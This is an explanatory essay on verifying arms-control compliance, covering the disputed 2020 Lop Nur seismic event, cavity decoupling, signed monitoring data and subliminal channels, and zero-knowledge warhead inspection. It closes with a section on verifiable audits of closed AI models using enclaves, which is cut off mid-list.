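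Seismometers detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, but the radionuclide stations were much less reliable. They found nothing after the second test, in 2009, and a station in Japan detected xenon only 55 days after the third, in 2013. Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but radioactive gas is needed to prove it was nuclear.

The record is good evidence that the network can detect a bomb of about a kiloton or more exploded in ordinary contact with rock. It is weaker evidence that it would catch a state trying to cheat, because North Korea announced its tests and wanted other governments to believe in them. North Korea also used the same site each time, so seismologists could compare each new signal with the last.

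Smaller events at the same site have been harder to interpret. In May 2010, stations in the region detected traces of radioactive gases, and some scientists suspected a very small test. Chinese seismologists later found a tiny tremor near the site on 12 May and thought it was an explosion of a few tonnes. An American-led group re-examined the recordings and concluded it was more like an earthquake. Phelan reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 local earthquakes since the testing began, so analysts have many natural tremors to tell apart from any small explosion.

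### Stations that fell silent

A host government can switch off a station on its own territory. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian missile range on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear specialists. The United States later attributed the explosion to a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Four IMS stations registered the blast. Within five days, at least four Russian radionuclide stations had stopped sending data. Two of them, at Dubna and Kirov, lay where the wind might have carried radioactive material.

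The station operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary in any case because the treaty was not in force. By 20 August, at least two Russian stations were transmitting again and had begun to supply the missing data. It is hard to believe that several stations failed by chance in the same week, but no outsider has proved that Moscow ordered the shutdown.

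Other governments noticed the gap within days because they could see which stations were sending data. Russia's own weather service then reported short-lived radioactive substances in a nearby city, which suggested that a reactor was involved. A host country can therefore withhold a station's readings, but other governments will notice, and it cannot stop stations abroad from sending theirs.

China has faced a similar charge. Piotrowski (2026), in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, writes that the US State Department's 2020 report said China had blocked access to data from its seismic stations. He concludes, apparently wrongly, that evidence about a test in June 2020 probably came from American sensors. A spokeswoman for the organisation said in April 2020 that China's stations had sent data continuously since the end of August 2019, after a gap that began in 2018.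 The signal that Washington later made public came from Kazakhstan.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, one of them on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had muffled its explosions to hide them. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test-ban treaty, which it has signed but not ratified. Earlier American reports had only expressed concern.

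The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the date of the alleged test. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. China had some reason to suspect this, because President Trump had said in October 2025 that the United States would start testing again "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno referred to this just before he made the accusation.

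Michigan Public (2026) reported on 11 February that Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, had checked the public seismic data for the day of the alleged explosion and found no sign of one near the Chinese test site at Lop Nur. However, the United States had published only the date of the alleged explosion.

The United States gave the remaining details on 17 February, when Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time. The station is about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur and belongs to the IMS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, so the United States had based its public case on data that China could also examine.

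Other scientists could now check the claim quickly because they had a time and a station. Floyd confirmed on the same day that the network had detected two very small events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. Two days later NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute that watches for nuclear tests, announced that it had independently found a small signal at that time from the Lop Nur region. During the previous eleven days, when the argument was about a date, outsiders had not been able to confirm that anything had happened.

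### Explosion or earthquake

An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions and mostly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Seismologists therefore compare the two kinds of wave. NORSAR found that the compressional waves in the June 2020 signal were strong relative to the shear waves, as they would be in an explosion.

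Yeaw told the Hudson audience there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything other than a single explosion. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, disagrees. The signal was weak and was recorded at a single station. An earthquake radiates more shear waves in some directions than in others, so a station in an unlucky position may record few of them, as it would from an explosion. With good recordings from several sides, analysts can rule out this possibility. NORSAR stated that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Newsday reported that Yeaw spoke more cautiously in Geneva the following week, calling the event "a probable explosion".

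The second event is awkward for the American account. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart. They lie roughly 100 kilometres south-east of the areas where China set off its underground tests, though a position based on so little data could easily be wrong by that much. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist who has studied Lop Nur, examined the trace that the State Department released. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* quotes his finding that another signal arrived from a similar direction about ten seconds before the one the Americans had marked. If the marked signal was a bomb, something else nearby had moved the ground just before it, whereas an aftershock or a collapsing cavity would have come afterwards. Two small earthquakes or two quarry blasts would fit the timing better, but the pair could be a coincidence, and Gibbons had not published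 a conclusion.

On 27 February 2022, a magnitude 4.8 event took place close to Lop Nur. In *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022) compared its waves with those of older events and found that they resembled those of past earthquakes more than those of past nuclear tests. Stations as far away as Alaska recorded the event well. This case differed from the June 2020 event because of its size. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, and the ground motion in 2022 was more than 100 times as large.

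Seismologists also know the positions of 18 past Lop Nur explosions precisely enough to calibrate IMS stations, according to Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, a research institute at Columbia University. But the ten documented tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes between 4.9 and 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Even the smallest shook the ground about 140 times as strongly as the disputed event.

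Piotrowski recalls that in 1997 the CIA mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. Washington dropped the suspicion when seismologists located the earthquake under the Kara Sea, well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Nobody has located the June 2020 event nearly as well.

### Searching with templates and satellites

Kitov tried to recover small events that the data centre's standard methods had missed. He used waveform cross-correlation, which slides the recording of a known event along the same station's record to find stretches with the same shape. Two events in nearly the same place send waves along nearly the same path, so their recordings look alike even when one is much weaker. The method can lower the detection threshold by about a factor of ten, which around Lop Nur would be a drop from about magnitude 4 to about 3.

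Kitov used 76 templates to search recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020 for events in an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometres. The search found 30 small events, 12 on each of the first two days and six on the third. The official bulletin listed only one event, of magnitude 3.87 at 10:38 on 22 June, which was too strong and too far away to be the alleged test.

Of the 30 events, 20 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. An even spread over the day would have put about 11 in those hours. Kitov takes the pattern as a hint that most were blasts in open-pit mines and other industrial activity. He may be right, but he does not say whether the hours are local. If they are in Universal Time, like his time for the bulletin event, they run from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. in Beijing, which fits a working day much less well.

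The study cannot confirm or refute the American claim. Kitov wrote it without knowing the alleged time of the explosion, 9:18, and he does not list the time of each event he found. The results were generated automatically, and no analyst has reviewed them. At the nearest stations, the method works only if the template and the hidden event are within several kilometres of each other, so 76 templates leave a large area uncovered. The templates also seem to come from a catalogue that starts in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, which would mean that none of them records a nuclear explosion.

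It helps show how common such tremors are. If even half of the 30 events are real, the region has several a day that are missing from the bulletin. A small event somewhere around Lop Nur on a given date would then be unremarkable, and the evidence for a nuclear test would have to come from the shape of the waves and their exact origin.

Satellite images did not help much either. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and found no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere at the site, or in the same area without leaving signs visible from above. Images from recent years are more suggestive. They show new housing, more equipment and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, though a state could want all of these for experiments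 that the treaty allows.

The US government may have better evidence than it has released. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear weapons at the Carnegie Endowment, takes the accusation seriously partly because of that possibility and partly because it fits many years of activity at the site. China might also have a motive, since it is expanding its arsenal fast and has carried out only 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. But Yeaw declined to tell Brumfiel whether the government had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. Outsiders can't give much weight to further evidence without knowing whether it exists, especially when the administration was looking for grounds to test.

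### Hiding an explosion in a cavity

The American charge depends on decoupling. A bomb that explodes in close contact with rock crushes and cracks it, sending out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb explodes in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads the pressure over the whole wall. When the cavity is large enough, the rock only flexes and springs back, and the wave is much weaker.

Both superpowers tried muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity. In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton nuclear explosion called Sterling in a cavity that an earlier test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. Liang cites National Research Council figures showing that the best result on record, in salt, cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70, and that the factor in hard rock would be 20 to 40. Kitov adds that chemical explosions in long, tunnel-like cavities have given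 factors of about five to ten.

Dando estimated that a magnitude of 2.75 would correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT if the explosion were not decoupled. The table uses 20 tonnes as an example.

| Where the bomb explodes | Reduction in apparent yield | Real yield behind a 20-tonne signal |
|---|---|---|
| In contact with rock | None | 20 tonnes |
| In a tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 100 to 200 tonnes |
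| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 400 to 800 tonnes |
| In a large cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 1,400 tonnes |

The same seismic recording is therefore consistent with explosions whose yields differ by a factor of 70. The 1980s dispute over the yields of Soviet tests concerned a factor of two or three.

These differences matter militarily because, according to figures Liang cites, tests below 100 tons could help with safety and simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve the design of more advanced weapons.

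The type of rock at Lop Nur is also in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez think the site suits decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. Liang writes that China's past tests there were in granite or other rock. The earlier test tunnels run into hills, not into the lake bed, so the lower factors seem more likely unless China has opened a new area.

Floyd estimated that the IMS can identify a nuclear test without decoupling down to about 500 tonnes, and the two events of June 2020 were far below that level. By simple arithmetic, a fully decoupled 10-kiloton bomb in hard rock could look like one of 250 to 500 tonnes. But decoupling requires a large cavity. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 metres in radius, which means digging out some 33,500 cubic metres of rock, or close to 90,000 tonnes of granite, and disposing of it where satellites could see. Hiding ten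 kilotons would mean removing ten times as much. Radioactive gas could also escape through cracks and give the test away, which is why Kitov considers thick salt the best place to hide one.

Seismologists can sometimes detect explosions far smaller than 500 tonnes at a known test site. Liang cites two experts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory who reported that templates from past explosions might let the network detect new ones of a few tons. But detecting an event that small is easier than proving what caused it, as the June 2020 signal illustrates.

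On 30 September 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, set off a decoupled chemical explosion in a tunnel at the Nevada test site to learn what one looks like. NNSA (2026) reports that researchers added radioactive tracers and surrounded the blast with seismometers, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and gas samplers. They will use the measurements to improve the models and software that detect hidden tests.

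The team knows the size and position of its own explosion, so it can calibrate its instruments and models. But it is calibrating them in Nevada for use in different rock, as American analysts did when they overestimated Soviet yields. NNSA also presents the Chinese test of 2020 as fact in its announcement, though the experiment provided no evidence that it took place. If the United States shared the recordings, Chinese and Norwegian seismologists could check whether the June 2020 signal resembles them.

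### What the shared recordings settled

The American government, the CTBTO and NORSAR all agree that the ground near Lop Nur moved at 9:18 on 22 June 2020, and they roughly agree on how strongly. The data had already been in the archive for more than five years, with copies open to every signatory, so Washington could not have invented the signal and Beijing could not have removed it. The recordings also almost rule out a test of several kilotons in ordinary contact with rock.

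They leave open whether the event was an explosion. Even if it was, chemical and nuclear explosions of the same size produce similar seismic signals. Piotrowski mentions, as one possible error, that the Americans mistook a large conventional detonation for a nuclear one.

There is also disagreement about what the treaty forbids. Liang writes that all the negotiating parties understood it to ban any explosion that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. But the text does not define a nuclear explosion, and Lewis told Michigan Public that China and Russia may think very small chain reactions are allowed. VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, notes that "hydronuclear" experiments, which release a little nuclear energy, would break a ban on any yield. Some of them release less energy than a few kilograms of TNT, which no distant seismometer could detect, so better recordings would not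 settle this disagreement.

I don't think the public evidence proves or disproves the American charge. Both governments have obvious motives for their positions, so their motives don't help settle the question.

### The inspection nobody can request

The treaty's negotiators expected disputes like this one and provided for on-site inspections. A state could request one by presenting evidence from the IMS or from its own sources. If at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approved, an international team would go to the site. It would listen for aftershocks, sample gas seeping from the ground, look for signs of digging and, if necessary, drill for radioactive debris.

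None of this is available until the treaty enters into force. It still needs ratification by nine of the 44 required states, including China, the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The United States and China are therefore both helping to block the procedure that could resolve their dispute over Lop Nur. China has indicated that it will ratify when the United States does.

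Even with the treaty in force, the case would have been difficult. An inspection area is limited to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction, so the two positions that Floyd gave would not both fit inside it. Inspectors would also have had to act quickly, because xenon-133, one of the gases they look for, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and argon-37 about every five weeks. By the time DiNanno made the accusation, more than five and a half years after the event, both would have decayed away. Only debris deep underground would have remained, and inspectors would have needed to know where to drill.

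The CTBTO continues to practise inspections, and in November 2026 it held a large field exercise in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that one group played the inspectors, another the inspected state and others the states that had requested the inspection. The organisers hid physical evidence in the landscape but used no nuclear material. Such an exercise can show whether the equipment and procedures work. But the players representing the inspected state have no real secret to protect, so it is a much poorer guide to how China or the United States would behave.

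Governments could open their test sites to each other without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. These experiments use plutonium but are not supposed to start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the detectors would let visitors confirm that none had started. Rodgers and Bermudez propose reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, Nevada and the Russian site on Novaya Zemlya. Both ideas resemble the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, and neither would prevent a host from running a different experiment in another tunnel after the visitors left. In *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a September speech to a Russian discussion forum, Daryl Kimball was still urging the nuclear powers to adopt such voluntary measures.

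## Proving that data from a rival's territory are genuine

When Russian monitoring stations stopped transmitting in August 2019, other governments noticed within days. A station that kept transmitting but sent false readings would be harder to notice. Any instrument on a rival's territory carries this risk, because the host can reach both the instrument and its data line.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on the problem for nearly two decades while designing unattended seismic stations that the United States and the Soviet Union could place on each other's soil under a test ban. Gustavus Simmons, who led the laboratory's work on cryptography, described the result in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He assumed that the two sides distrust each other and that both will cheat if they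 can.

### Forgery and espionage

The monitor, meaning the state that relies on the data, fears that the host will forge them. The monitor could prevent this by encrypting everything the station sends, but then the host couldn't tell whether the station was reporting on military radio traffic as well as earthquakes. The host therefore wants to be able to read everything the station sends, and the monitor still needs proof that nobody has changed it.

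Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) describes an early compromise. The station sent its data unencrypted in one-second blocks, each with a check word, a number calculated from the data and a secret key. The host could read the data at once but could not calculate the right check word for altered data. The keys were in an underground unit next to the seismometers, behind a shield against probing with radiation. The unit changed the keys periodically and destroyed them if anyone tried to raise it.

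The monitor verifies check words of this kind with the same secret key that generates them, so it can also forge them. Washington could have accused Moscow of a nuclear test with a forged recording, and no third government could have told it from a real one. The host also has to trust that the check words don't contain coded messages. It can't confirm this without the key, and if it had the key in advance, it could forge data itself.

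### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses two keys, one for signing and another for checking:

1. The station generates both keys. The private key stays inside, and the public key goes to everyone, including the host.
2. For each block of data, the station calculates a signature from the data and the private key.
3. The host reads the data, uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches, and passes both on.
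4. The monitor makes the same check, which fails if the host has changed a single digit.

Small numbers can show how RSA, a widely used signature method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the reading 4, the station calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by calculating 16³ = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves 4, the original reading. A host that wanted to report 5 instead would need the private key to sign it. In this example the host could find the key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

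A host could also try to forge a transmission by guessing. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a station that adds 16 zeros to the end of a 48-bit message and encrypts the result with its private key. Only one in 65,536 possible 64-bit transmissions decrypts to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a forger who guesses will almost always be caught.

Signatures created a new way to cheat. A government embarrassed by a signed recording could say that an official had defected with the private key and that the recording was a forgery. The remedy, described in Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, was to generate the keys inside the instrument package only after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever had them.

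Simmons's 1988 design went further by linking two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. A forger would need the cooperation of every party, and each party needed to trust only the part it had supplied. No data were secret from anyone, and no government could undermine the evidence for the others by leaking its own key. The design solved only part of the problem. Simmons called it a complete technical solution, but he assumed that a working sensor existed and that all cheating would consist of forging, altering or replaying its data.

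### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons also found that a signature could itself carry a secret message, through what he called a subliminal channel. In the simplest case, two different signatures are valid for the same reading. The host checks whichever one arrives and finds nothing wrong, but an accomplice who knows how the station chose between them learns one extra bit, a 0 or a 1.

Some signature methods leave room for much more, because they use a fresh random number each time. One such method, published by Taher ElGamal in the 1980s, has a public prime number p, a public base w and a secret key u. The signer also publishes k, the remainder when w to the power u is divided by p. To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates x as the remainder of w to the power r, and finds the y that satisfies

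m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

where "mod" means that only remainders after division by p − 1 count. The signature is the pair x and y.

For example, if p = 23, w = 5 and u = 6, then k = 8. To sign the reading 9 with r = 3, the signer gets x = 10 and y = 5. The host checks that 5⁹ and 8¹⁰ × 10⁵ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 11, so the host accepts the signature. But if the signer chose 3 as a message, an accomplice who knows that u is 6 can recover it by putting the other numbers into the equation and solving for r. The host can't tell this signature from an innocent one, because any permitted value of r would have passed the check.

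An accomplice doesn't need the secret key to receive a short message. Anderson describes how a signer using the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American government standard related to ElGamal's method, could hide ten bits in a signature. The signer tries random numbers until ten agreed bits of the signature match the message. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which a computer can do easily.

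Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. In Anderson's account, trucks would have shuffled 100 missiles among the silos, and a Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed a single bit, for "missile" or "no missile". A silo's number would have taken only ten bits to encode. If the Soviet equipment could have hidden those bits in its signature, the Soviet Union would have known which silos to target.

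The historical details are less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports that experts had already approved the design when Simmons found the flaw, and that the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. The blog relies on what Simmons recalled about 20 years later. One reader doubted the story's treaty background, and Simmons may have confused Minuteman with the MX, a later missile that the Carter administration did plan to move among shelters. The United States never built the system because of its cost, not the flaw.

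The standard remedy is a method like basic RSA, in which each message has only one valid signature, so the signer has nothing to choose. Signature methods can also fail completely. A week after Simmons presented the 1985 paper at a conference, the mathematician John Pollard broke the signature scheme that offered the most practical example of a subliminal channel. Anyone who breaks a scheme can forge old recordings as well as new ones, so it helps if several governments have kept their own copies from the start.

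### How the monitoring network signs its data

The International Monitoring System (IMS) adopted public-key signatures. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), Timothy Draelos of Sandia had recommended them for both the data and the commands sent to the stations. Stations that transmit continuously divide their data into frames. They sign each sensor's data separately, and in the newer format they also sign the whole frame. A tamper-resistant device at the station holds the private key.

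Agreeing on whose keys to trust proved harder than signing the data. If one official could register a station's public key, that official could substitute another key and forge the station's data. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, by Crawford and Chadwick, describes how an international monitoring body dealt with this problem. The body is unnamed, but its methods and history closely match those of the CTBTO.

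A team at the station watches the equipment generate its keys, then sends the public key to a central office in messages that the observers sign. Several officials must agree that the messages are genuine before the office issues a certificate, the electronic document that ties the key to the station. The designers considered splitting the office's signing key mathematically among several countries, but decided against it because some such schemes had known weaknesses and none worked in practice with DSA.

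The participating governments had political reasons for preferring DSA to RSA. RSA can encrypt messages as well as sign them, and many states did not want to help spread encryption technology. But DSA signatures can hide messages, while basic RSA signatures cannot. A station that signs one frame every 30 seconds makes 2,880 signatures a day. With ten hidden bits in each, it could secretly send 3,600 bytes a day, about a page of text. There is no public evidence that any station has done this, and the motive is weaker than it was for missile silos because the stations' locations are public. The organisation could also inspect some of the signing software. In 2019 CTBTO engineers reported adding a newer method, ECDSA, to the station software. Like DSA, it normally uses a fresh random number for each signature, so its signatures can hide messages in the same way.

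Crawford and Chadwick judged the system a qualified success. When they wrote, in the early 2000s, a quarter to a third of the sites were sending signed data. Users who understood the system trusted it but disliked the extra work, while many who did not understand it found it too burdensome. The organisation had not yet implemented a planned rule that several people must approve commands to a station. The procedures for managing cryptographic keys still need trained staff, and the CTBTO held a three-day course for the people who run them in April 2026.

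### What a signature cannot show

A valid signature proves that a particular device signed the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the sensor was measuring the right thing. The radionuclide stations in the IMS, for example, draw air through a filter. If a host fed clean air into the intake through a hose, the station would record clean air, and the signature on that record would be valid.

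Seismometers are harder to fool. Anderson describes how engineers put them in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who drills towards the instrument shakes it, so the seismometer will probably record the attack. A host can't easily replace the ground around it either. For sensors that are easier to reach, engineers use several kinds of protection:

- **Tamper detection.** A design from Sandia National Laboratories (2019) puts the sensor in an enclosure that erases the private key if someone opens it. Every message also has a number one higher than the last, which exposes missing or repeated messages.
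- **Seals.** In the 1980s Sandia developed a seal for spent nuclear fuel stored underwater. Inspectors read its unique pattern with ultrasound, and removing the seal destroys the pattern.
- **Cameras.** Sandia also built a video system for the IAEA that authenticated the signal between camera and recorder. It took a picture every 1 to 99 minutes, so inspectors had to choose an interval shorter than the time needed to move something.
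- **Overlap.** If several stations cover the same area, a host has to deceive all of them, including those in other countries. *Putting the CTBT into practice* counts this among the protections of the IMS.

These measures can show that someone interfered, but the interference may already have destroyed the evidence. They are also much less useful if the manufacturer built a hidden function into the instrument before anyone sealed it. Sandia's designers therefore considered "cut and choose", a procedure in which one side makes several identical devices and the other picks some at random to take apart.

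Suppose a manufacturer delivers ten devices, and the other side chooses one to use and dismantles the remaining nine. A single rigged device escapes discovery only if it is the one chosen for use, which has a 10% chance. If two or more are rigged, at least one is sure to be dismantled. With 100 devices, the chance that a single rigged one escapes discovery falls to 1%. These figures assume that the people dismantling the devices would recognise a hidden function.

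### Measuring a warhead without seeing it

Unlike seismic data, the design of a nuclear warhead can't be open to everyone. If two states agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to know that the object in a sealed container is a real warhead and not a dummy. They could measure the radiation it gives off, but a detailed gamma-ray spectrum can reveal which materials are inside and something about their amounts and arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear-armed states to help others acquire nuclear weapons, so they can't show such data to inspectors from states without them.

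An information barrier is meant to solve this problem. A detector and a computer sit inside a shielded enclosure, and inspectors outside see only a green or red light. The computer can determine which light to show in two ways.

An attribute test checks whether an object has a few agreed properties. American scientists showed such a system to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in August 2000, using a real plutonium weapon component. The system checked whether the object contained plutonium, how old the plutonium was, and whether it was weapons-grade, above a certain mass, metal rather than oxide, and symmetrical. Inspectors need no secret reference data, and the same test can work for different kinds of warhead. But any lump of plutonium with the right properties will pass, so a state could present one and keep the warhead.

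With a template, the computer compares the object's radiation with a stored recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System worked this way. A dummy has to match the whole recording, which is much harder than passing a few thresholds. But the recording is secret, and the two sides have to protect it from theft and alteration between inspections. They also need a genuine warhead to start with. A state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, so inspectors might choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile and guard it until it is measured.

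From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on attribute tests under the Trilateral Initiative, so that the IAEA could check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. The three parties never put the scheme into operation, but Russian specialists later built a system of this kind and demonstrated it in 2009 at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory.

### Zero-knowledge measurement

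An information barrier records the secret and then hides it. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* that inspectors use a measurement that never records the secret. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods by which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain it with marbles. A host has two cups and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without saying how many. If each cup holds 30, the host secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both contain 100, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but not that they held 30.

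If the cups held different numbers, the host could prepare the buckets to match and hope that the inspector paired each cup with the intended bucket, which happens half the time. The chance of going undetected in all n rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, about 3% after five rounds and one in 1,024 after ten.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. A source fires neutrons through the object at an array of detectors, which record a kind of X-ray picture. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with the negative of the picture that a genuine warhead would produce. If a genuine warhead would add 1,000 neutrons to a detector's count, the host might start that detector at 4,000. The inspector randomly assigns one set of preloaded detectors to the reference warhead and another to the object under test. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up at about 5,000 and the picture is blank.

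Random variation in the neutron counts doesn't reveal the secret, because the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose spread depends only on its average. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so a total that averages 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 71 whether the warhead contributed 1,000 neutrons or 2,000. But if a dummy let through 1,400 neutrons where a warhead would let through 1,000, the total would be about 5,400, more than five standard deviations too high.

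The secrecy depends on the host's honesty and care. If the object does not match, the picture is no longer blank and shows where the two differ. This gives the host a good reason not to cheat, but an honest host who positions a warhead badly could also reveal part of its design.

Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the method in 2016 with patterns of aluminium and steel cubes instead of warheads. They could tell whether two patterns matched without recording either one. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so nobody had to trust a computer to do the counting.

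Neutron measurements can distinguish two arrangements of the same metals, but they can fail to distinguish some different materials. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a technique that identifies particular isotopes, variants of an element that differ in mass. They fired high-energy photons through the object and then into a foil whose composition only the host would know. The foil scrambles the result in the same way for every object, so inspectors can compare two objects without learning what either contains. In experiments published in 2018, the group distinguished warhead stand-ins containing uranium from hoaxes in which lead replaced the uranium. These results are encouraging for the physics, but neither group tested its method on a real warhead or against a host trying to defeat it.

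### Equipment that only one side built

Whichever side builds the detector, the other has to trust it. If inspectors bring their own, the host may fear that it contains a hidden transmitter or memory. If the host supplies it, the inspectors may fear that it has a secret switch that triggers a false pass. The host also has to be sure the equipment is safe to use near a nuclear weapon, so it will insist on examining anything the inspectors bring.

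Random selection helps less with warheads than with seismometers. An instrument that has measured a secret object may retain some trace of it, so the host will not let inspectors take the instrument home. They can instead take home an identical one that the host did not use. But a modern chip contains millions or billions of transistors, and a malicious change might involve only a few. If the manufacturer put the same hidden function in every copy, comparing the copies would not reveal it.

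Britain and Norway tried to avoid the problem by designing an information barrier together. They kept the electronics simple, and both could study the whole design. Their approach is a useful model, but the two countries are allies, and neither had a strong reason to sabotage the equipment.

In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Glaser proposed a different solution and built a prototype information barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Its designers are very unlikely to have planned to deceive warhead inspectors decades later, and the chip is simple enough to examine under a microscope. Someone could still swap an old chip for a doctored copy, but inspectors could check for that much more easily than for a small change in a modern processor. With the droplet detectors, inspectors don't have to trust a processor to make the measurement, but they still have to trust the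 neutron source and how the host handles the object.

None of these approaches lets two hostile states verify a complex modern computer that one of them has made. Proposals to build checks into AI chips face the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for such proposals.

### What treaties have used

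The IMS signs data every day, although its treaty is not in force. IAEA inspectors have long relied on seals and cameras, and by 1989 they had more than 200 film-camera systems in place. That year Sandia National Laboratories reported that a monitoring portal based on one of its designs had recently been installed in the Soviet Union, where, under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors checked missiles leaving a factory.

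Treaty inspectors have measured radiation from warheads, but only in simple ways. Under the intermediate-range treaty, American inspectors used neutron detectors to check that a closed canister held a permitted Soviet missile with one warhead rather than a banned one with three. Under New START, inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object was non-nuclear, as declared. Inspectors could answer both of these narrow questions without a detailed spectrum.

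No treaty inspection has used an electronic information barrier or a zero-knowledge measurement to confirm that a warhead is genuine. The main reason is probably political. American and Russian treaties have limited missiles, launchers and deployed warheads but have never required inspectors to watch warheads being dismantled, so governments have had little reason to settle the remaining technical problems. Mayhew and colleagues describe a recent workshop in Vienna at which 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers practised negotiating how to verify warheads.

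## Trials of AI tests that an outsider can verify

The developer of a closed AI model keeps its weights, the billions of trained numbers that determine its behaviour, secret because anyone with a copy can run the model. The evaluator keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Testing through the developer's own online service exposes the questions because the developer receives them in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out.

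Researchers have built prototypes that let two rival parties run a test together and give outsiders evidence of what they ran. Some prototypes use a computer with a chip that produces a signed record of the software it is running. Others produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular answer.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a Chinese developer has a closed model and an American institute has 500 secret questions about breaking into computer networks. The steps below broadly follow the design in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

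1. Both parties commit. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The developer publishes the fingerprint of its weights, and the institute that of its questions and scoring program. Neither can now swap its file unnoticed.
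2. Both parties load their files into an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the computer's operator can't read it. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, and the chip signs a statement of which software has started and which public key it holds. This statement is the attestation. Each party compares it with the published program before encrypting its file for the enclave, so the operator can't substitute a program that copies the weights or leaks the questions.
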